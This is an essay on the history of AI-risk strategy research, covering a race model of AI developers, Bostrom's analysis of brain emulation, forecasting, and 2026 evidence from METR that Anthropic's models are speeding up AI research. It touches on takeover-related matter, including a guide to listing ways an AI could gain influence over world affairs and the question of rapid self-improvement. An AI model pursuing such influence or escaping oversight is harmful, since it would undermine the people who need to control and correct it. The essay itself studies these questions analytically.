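In a footnote to his report, Yudkowsky notes that a Friendly AI team might make its AI prove that each change to itself was correct, which would slow the team down against less careful rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model of a race between such rivals, the subject of question 4.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

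The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, for three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

In the third situation, suppose the leading team is ahead by *Δ* and has chosen safety *s*. The second-place team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to that team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second-place team therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. When *Δ* is close to zero, this limit is too, so two teams that know they are almost level will take hardly any precautions.

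With two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, it is safest for the teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But in the second row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for all the teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

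Adding teams usually increases the risk, again with an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In the model, Armstrong's March 2012 suggestion that AI companies own shares in one another would lower *e*, and with it the risk. He also proposed making companies disclose their AI work and rewarding interim results, but these measures would give the teams more information, which usually raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues added that secrecy can damage the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement, so the finding is a poor argument for keeping everything secret. The model does not include inspectors, or small accidents that might frighten the teams into slowing down, and it assumes that the first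 AI determines the whole outcome.

Armstrong knew about question 4 because he had answered it on LessWrong. But the paper's references don't include the list, and he and Shulman had been writing about AI arms races since 2009.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in 2014, about two years after Wei Dai asked for a document arguing for a specific strategy. It reached readers outside SI's circle. For example, Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, for the academic journal *Futures*.

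Bostrom added a consideration about whether to push brain emulation that the 2011 workshop's tiebreaker had not covered. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a reading-group post, summarizes his argument. Emulation probably makes the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but ordinary AI may still follow, and humanity then has to survive a second transition. As an invented example, if going straight to AI carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, emulation 20%, and the later move to AI 30%, each step would be safer than the direct route, but the total risk of taking both would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%.

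The second transition might go better because emulations would already be fast and numerous. A new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and they might be better placed than humans to control it. Bostrom was less sure that emulations themselves would be safe. They might inherit human values, but humans are often unkind, and a copy good enough to do paid work might not be accurate enough to keep the original person's values.

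People hoped emulation would lead to a slower takeoff. This would give them more time to keep control, but it would also make a "multipolar" outcome more likely, with many powerful AIs or groups and none in charge. Bostrom thought this was bad on balance. He was also wary of faster computer hardware, because it would bring AI sooner, let people build it by brute force with less understanding of how it worked, and give small and possibly careless projects a better chance.

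He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who doubted that humans could learn to control AI unaided, worried less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Donors could see which of their beliefs mattered, but they still had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as Wei Dai had feared.

The book probably owes little to the list, because Bostrom was already writing it when Muehlhauser posted the questions.

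### New lists of projects

In 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared, Muehlhauser was compiling short proposals for several hundred doctoral theses or long papers that might improve the chances of a good outcome from AI. They were much more specific than the 2012 questions. Question 1 had been the general one of how to predict technology, and he now wanted larger surveys of AI experts and a measure of how many researchers the field had in each decade. For question 8, on governments, he proposed finding out which software projects governments monitor and whether they had ever nationalized one. For question 20, he wanted to know whether any narrow AI program had ever had a small takeoff. The best candidate was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from around 1980, but Lenat's descriptions were ambiguous and nobody had the source code.

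Katja Grace, who had been Yudkowsky's research assistant on the 2013 report, helped Muehlhauser turn some of the ideas into instructions. *Project guide* explains how to compile a list of concrete ways in which an AI could gain influence over world affairs. The researcher should collect ideas from LessWrong, specialists and fiction, check whether each is plausible, and leave out any that would be dangerous to publish. The guide names journals that might take the result and suggests talking to Bostrom. Another guide draws on the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on intelligence and rationality, which bears on a question missing from the 2012 list, whether smarter people would handle AI better.

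In 2014 Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts, a project to gather evidence on how AI would develop. Christiano was a computer scientist whom Muehlhauser had counted among the few strategists worth reading. Early on, the project collected data on the falling price of computing power and searched for technologies that had improved very suddenly, finding cases such as nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. If such jumps are rare, a hard takeoff is somewhat less likely, although AI might be able to improve itself, which most of those technologies could not do.

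AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a workshop in January 2015, refers readers to Muehlhauser's list of "superintelligence strategy" questions for more ideas. One of its own projects was to study how far ahead of its rivals the leading team in ordinary software usually is, and how often the lead changes. Another was to use past expropriations to judge whether human investors could expect to keep their property while much faster minds lived through ages of history. *Superintelligence 27* also credits a list of his with inspiring some of its suggested projects, including research on the likely timing of brain emulation.

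The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also drew on Muehlhauser's work. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which it wrote partly to give its grant applicants ideas, thanks him for "his list of potential strategic research projects". The survey covers forecasts of AI progress, takeoff and brain emulation.

These credits are good evidence that Muehlhauser's lists influenced what other people proposed to study. They almost certainly refer to the 2014 projects, since "superintelligence strategy" was his name for those, and *Superintelligence 27* relates the list to parts of Bostrom's book. The same person wrote the 2012 questions and the later projects, and their subjects overlap, so the questions may have shaped the projects. But the overlap is weak evidence of this, because forecasting, takeoff and emulation were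 standard subjects at SI and FHI before 2012.

MIRI was turning to technical work. Its problems in 2014 included "tiling agents", AIs that rewrite their own code and need to be sure that each new version will keep the original purpose. An AI could try to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. But Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI runs into trouble if its successor reasons by the same rules. MIRI's researchers could sometimes avoid this difficulty in simple models. Mathematicians could start on such a problem without months of background reading, as Muehlhauser had hoped in 2012. One mathematician, Nik Weaver, worked on it with no previous knowledge of MIRI.

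Winning over AI researchers was harder. Steinhardt argued in January 2014 that MIRI's main obstacle was a difference in culture and ways of communicating (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014, *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy*). He would start the argument from badly engineered software and society's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited about the framing. *So You Want to Save the World*, which had supplied thirteen of the 25 questions, now carries a note that it is "very out-of-date" and refers readers to MIRI's research agenda.

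## What became of the main questions, 2016 to 2026

After leaving MIRI, Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It was considering how to fund the small field of AI risk research and wanted to know how other young fields had grown. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he returned to the example from question 8, Drexler and molecular nanotechnology.

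Drexler's idea was a discouraging example, having attracted little money or scientific attention after thirty years of advocacy. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative largely left him out and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science. The idea may have stalled because it is unworkable, but Muehlhauser noticed that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, had stalled in a similar way. Advocates of both had courted the public before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the chemists and cryobiologists they needed as allies. Those scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

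SI had taken some of the same risks by building a popular audience before publishing much research. But Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether these mistakes had held back either field, and he had chosen his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research.

Bioethics was a more hopeful precedent. In the 1960s, American doctors mostly treated ethical questions as a distraction, so theologians and philosophers took them up. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the new bioethicists were ready. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser thought $10 million to $20 million of early funding had probably played a major part.

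This suggests that AI researchers should have advice ready before governments want it. But the bioethicists succeeded largely because doctors had abandoned the subject. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over it, bioethicists had much less influence. AI companies employ safety researchers and write their own safety policies, so outside experts may be in a position closer to that of the European bioethicists.

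### Little agreement on what would help

Question 7, on which interventions to prioritize, became harder to answer. By 2021 Muehlhauser was leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, so the 2011 workshop's tiebreaker on brain emulation was in dispute.

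Muehlhauser warned that several people, himself included, had tried for years to clarify the strategy without much success. Wei Dai had doubted in 2012 that usable recommendations would come soon, and those doubts had held up well. Muehlhauser advised people to build skills and credibility for a possible "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions would be made. He thought that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

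AI Impacts published a list of key questions in December 2020. It includes several that are missing from Muehlhauser's 2012 list: when human-level AI will arrive, how much danger it will pose, whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals as agents, what the first human-level systems will cost, and whether there will be warning signs. It has nothing about a Friendly AI team, arms races, funding or recruitment. Nearly all of the list is about what will happen, with a single line on what people's choices might change.

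### Forecasting

In 2011, Muehlhauser found no proven way to predict technology over the long term. Over a decade later, Convergence Analysis, a research group, was no more optimistic about predicting AI. It pointed to a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, domain experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions, debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging.

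The group recommended scenario planning, which means testing a plan against several possible futures. In 2012, Armstrong had suggested much the same for takeoff. Business and military planners had used the method for decades, so it is also a partial answer to question 25, on how other fields approach strategy. However, the number of possible scenarios grows quickly as variables are added. One study of European competition law used five variables and had 486 combinations. Another study had 14 variables and over 15 million combinations. Its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the quality of the scenarios depends on the forecasts they were meant to supplement.

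Some forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected and found that nearly all of them had expected less.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
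| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

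Todd had expected more progress than most people but still underestimated it, and gave two explanations. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low benchmark scores. If scores tend to double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Company leaders' predictions were comparatively accurate. Their six-month predictions were about right if read as six to 18 months.

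This supports Muehlhauser's hope that extrapolating measured trends would work, at least over a year or two. It is much weaker evidence about the long-term forecasts that question 1 was about. Even with good forecasts of test scores, it is hard to forecast the consequences. Most forecasters badly underestimated the models' abilities but were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

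AI can now do some of the forecasting. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its benchmark. In a tournament that summer on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

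Strategists mostly need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make than unconditional ones. For example, a donor in 2012 wanted to know how the chance of a good outcome would change if someone paid for brain scanning. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are also difficult to score, because only one of the two futures happens.

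### Takeoff

The best evidence on question 20 comes from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff there from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster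 growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes a lot more than doubling the work of researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

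Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labor and experiments equal weight, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guessed that AI was now multiplying research labor by about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of 12, but neither number is a measurement.

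Cotra thought that naively extrapolating the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, whose team wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.

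But METR's figure does not show that progress will keep accelerating. If the pace doubles once and then stays constant, there is no intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) broke the feedback loop into steps: better models supply more research labor, that labor adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson thought the evidence for the first step was much stronger than before. The second was less certain, because extra labor helps only if there is enough computing power for experiments. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labor clearly helped, but a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concluded, "It could still go either way."

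This is close to Yudkowsky's 2013 question of whether each round of improvement would be enough to produce the next. It also clarifies Muehlhauser's question about slow experiments in the physical world. The experiments that matter most at present run on chips, which have to be made in factories.

So far takeoff has been slow enough for outsiders to spend eleven weeks measuring it, which would have been impossible if one laboratory had overtaken all the others within days. It has still surprised people who study it closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

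### Races and secrecy

The same assessment shows how questions 3 and 4, on dangerous information and arms races, have merged. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help its competitors move faster. In 2012, people at SI worried about publishing decision theory. The sensitive information is now ordinary engineering data, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and analyses of bottlenecks.

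The redactions removed important information. METR reported no significant bottlenecks over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, and the case for a hard takeoff depends heavily on them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives another example. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

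The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already had.

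The race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013 casts doubt on this way of dividing public from private information. In their model, teams usually take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Anthropic's redactions hide its methods, which may stop rivals from catching up, but everyone can now read that it is improving its models twice as fast as before. But the race model leaves out voters and regulators, who need to know the pace of improvement to act on it.

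In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and AP (2026) reported METR's findings amid other calls for a slowdown. In the race model, a company could sincerely want this and still race, because a leader that slows down alone lets the second-place team overtake it. An insincere company would have the same reason to keep racing, so the call alone is little evidence of how Anthropic would behave if others agreed to stop.

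Governments have joined the race too. In *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research questions from about 2024, Barnard and Robertson discuss the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China. One aim was to keep Chinese production of advanced chips as far behind as possible. In the 2013 model, the leader's level of safety can be at most *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If export controls raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised enmity to 1, the limit would fall to 0.3. A bigger lead therefore allows more safety only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion than the lead.

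Barnard doubted that international agreements on AI would matter much. Pakistan, India and Israel wanted nuclear weapons and stayed out of the non-proliferation treaty, so the treaty may be less successful than it looks. He also had the impression, from the history of nuclear weapons, that American officers would accept large risks for a slightly better chance of winning a war. If that is right, it counts against Armstrong's preference in 2012 for military development of AI. Better security against theft might help more than agreements, because companies that trust their security may feel less pressure to race. In question 17, Muehlhauser had treated security mainly as an expense for a Friendly AI team.

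### Which problems to leave to AI

In 2012, question 11 was mainly about whether an AI could do the philosophy behind Friendly AI. Some strategy researchers now use a version of it to choose what to work on. They expect AI to greatly increase the capacity for strategy research, so they think people should concentrate on the questions behind decisions that cannot wait until then, such as which checks and balances will fail first and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They think the question of how to divide up the galaxies can wait, as can most work on acausal trade, one of Muehlhauser's examples of a possibly dangerous topic.

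Critics reply that nobody can be sure the help will arrive in time. Engineering ability might improve rapidly well before philosophical ability does, or the best systems might not be available to outsiders. Persuading a government may take years, even with good advice.

Suppose two questions are equally important, and the value of an extra hour on either is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it. Let *p* be the chance that AI will later do so much work on one of them that today's work makes no difference. The best division gives that question 1 − *p* times as many hours as the other. At *p* = 0.5 it gets half as many, and at *p* = 0.9 it gets a tenth as many. Postponing a question almost completely therefore makes sense only for someone who is very sure that AI will provide this help. Supporters of postponing think such confidence is sometimes reasonable. For example, people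 before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

The evidence so far supports delegating problems to AI when people can check the answers. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which is a good sign for delegating technical questions like those MIRI was giving to mathematicians in 2014. Answers to strategic questions are harder to check. Muehlhauser had said it took months of conversation to tell whether a person was good at strategy, and a fluent AI could be at least as hard to judge.

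### Brain emulation

By 2020, brain emulation, the focus of the 2011 workshop, had become a side issue. AI Impacts kept it only as an example of a path to human-level AI, next to a question about the role of neuroscience that resembles question 15. In his 2021 essay, Muehlhauser listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative. Most of it was about AI timelines, the returns from training larger models, and the supply of chips. The exception was *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy of emulated minds.

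In 2012, strategists compared brain emulation with AI built from scratch, which many of them expected to need deep new theory. Developers instead made rapid progress by training large models on data. Todd credits recent gains to this training, to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), to giving models more time to think, and to software that lets them act as agents. None of these methods requires scanning a brain. Developers also had something to sell at each stage, and the revenue helped pay for the next, whereas a half-finished brain emulation has few buyers.

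This changes the answer to question 2 more than any argument about safety does. Suppose emulation now has a 1% chance of arriving first, and a donor could double it. If the chance of a good outcome is 14% with AI built from scratch, as the workshop estimated, and a generous 50% with emulation, the donor would improve humanity's overall chances by 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.14), or about a third of a percentage point. The risk of helping neuromorphic AI would reduce that gain. Question 16, on how to make uploads safely, has lost most of its urgency for the same reason.

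Wei Dai's main hope for emulation was that it would give careful people far more time to think. A commenter objected in 2012 that rival AI projects would get the extra time too. Cotra gives a similar description of Anthropic, saying its researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. It is unclear how much of that extra time goes to safety. METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.
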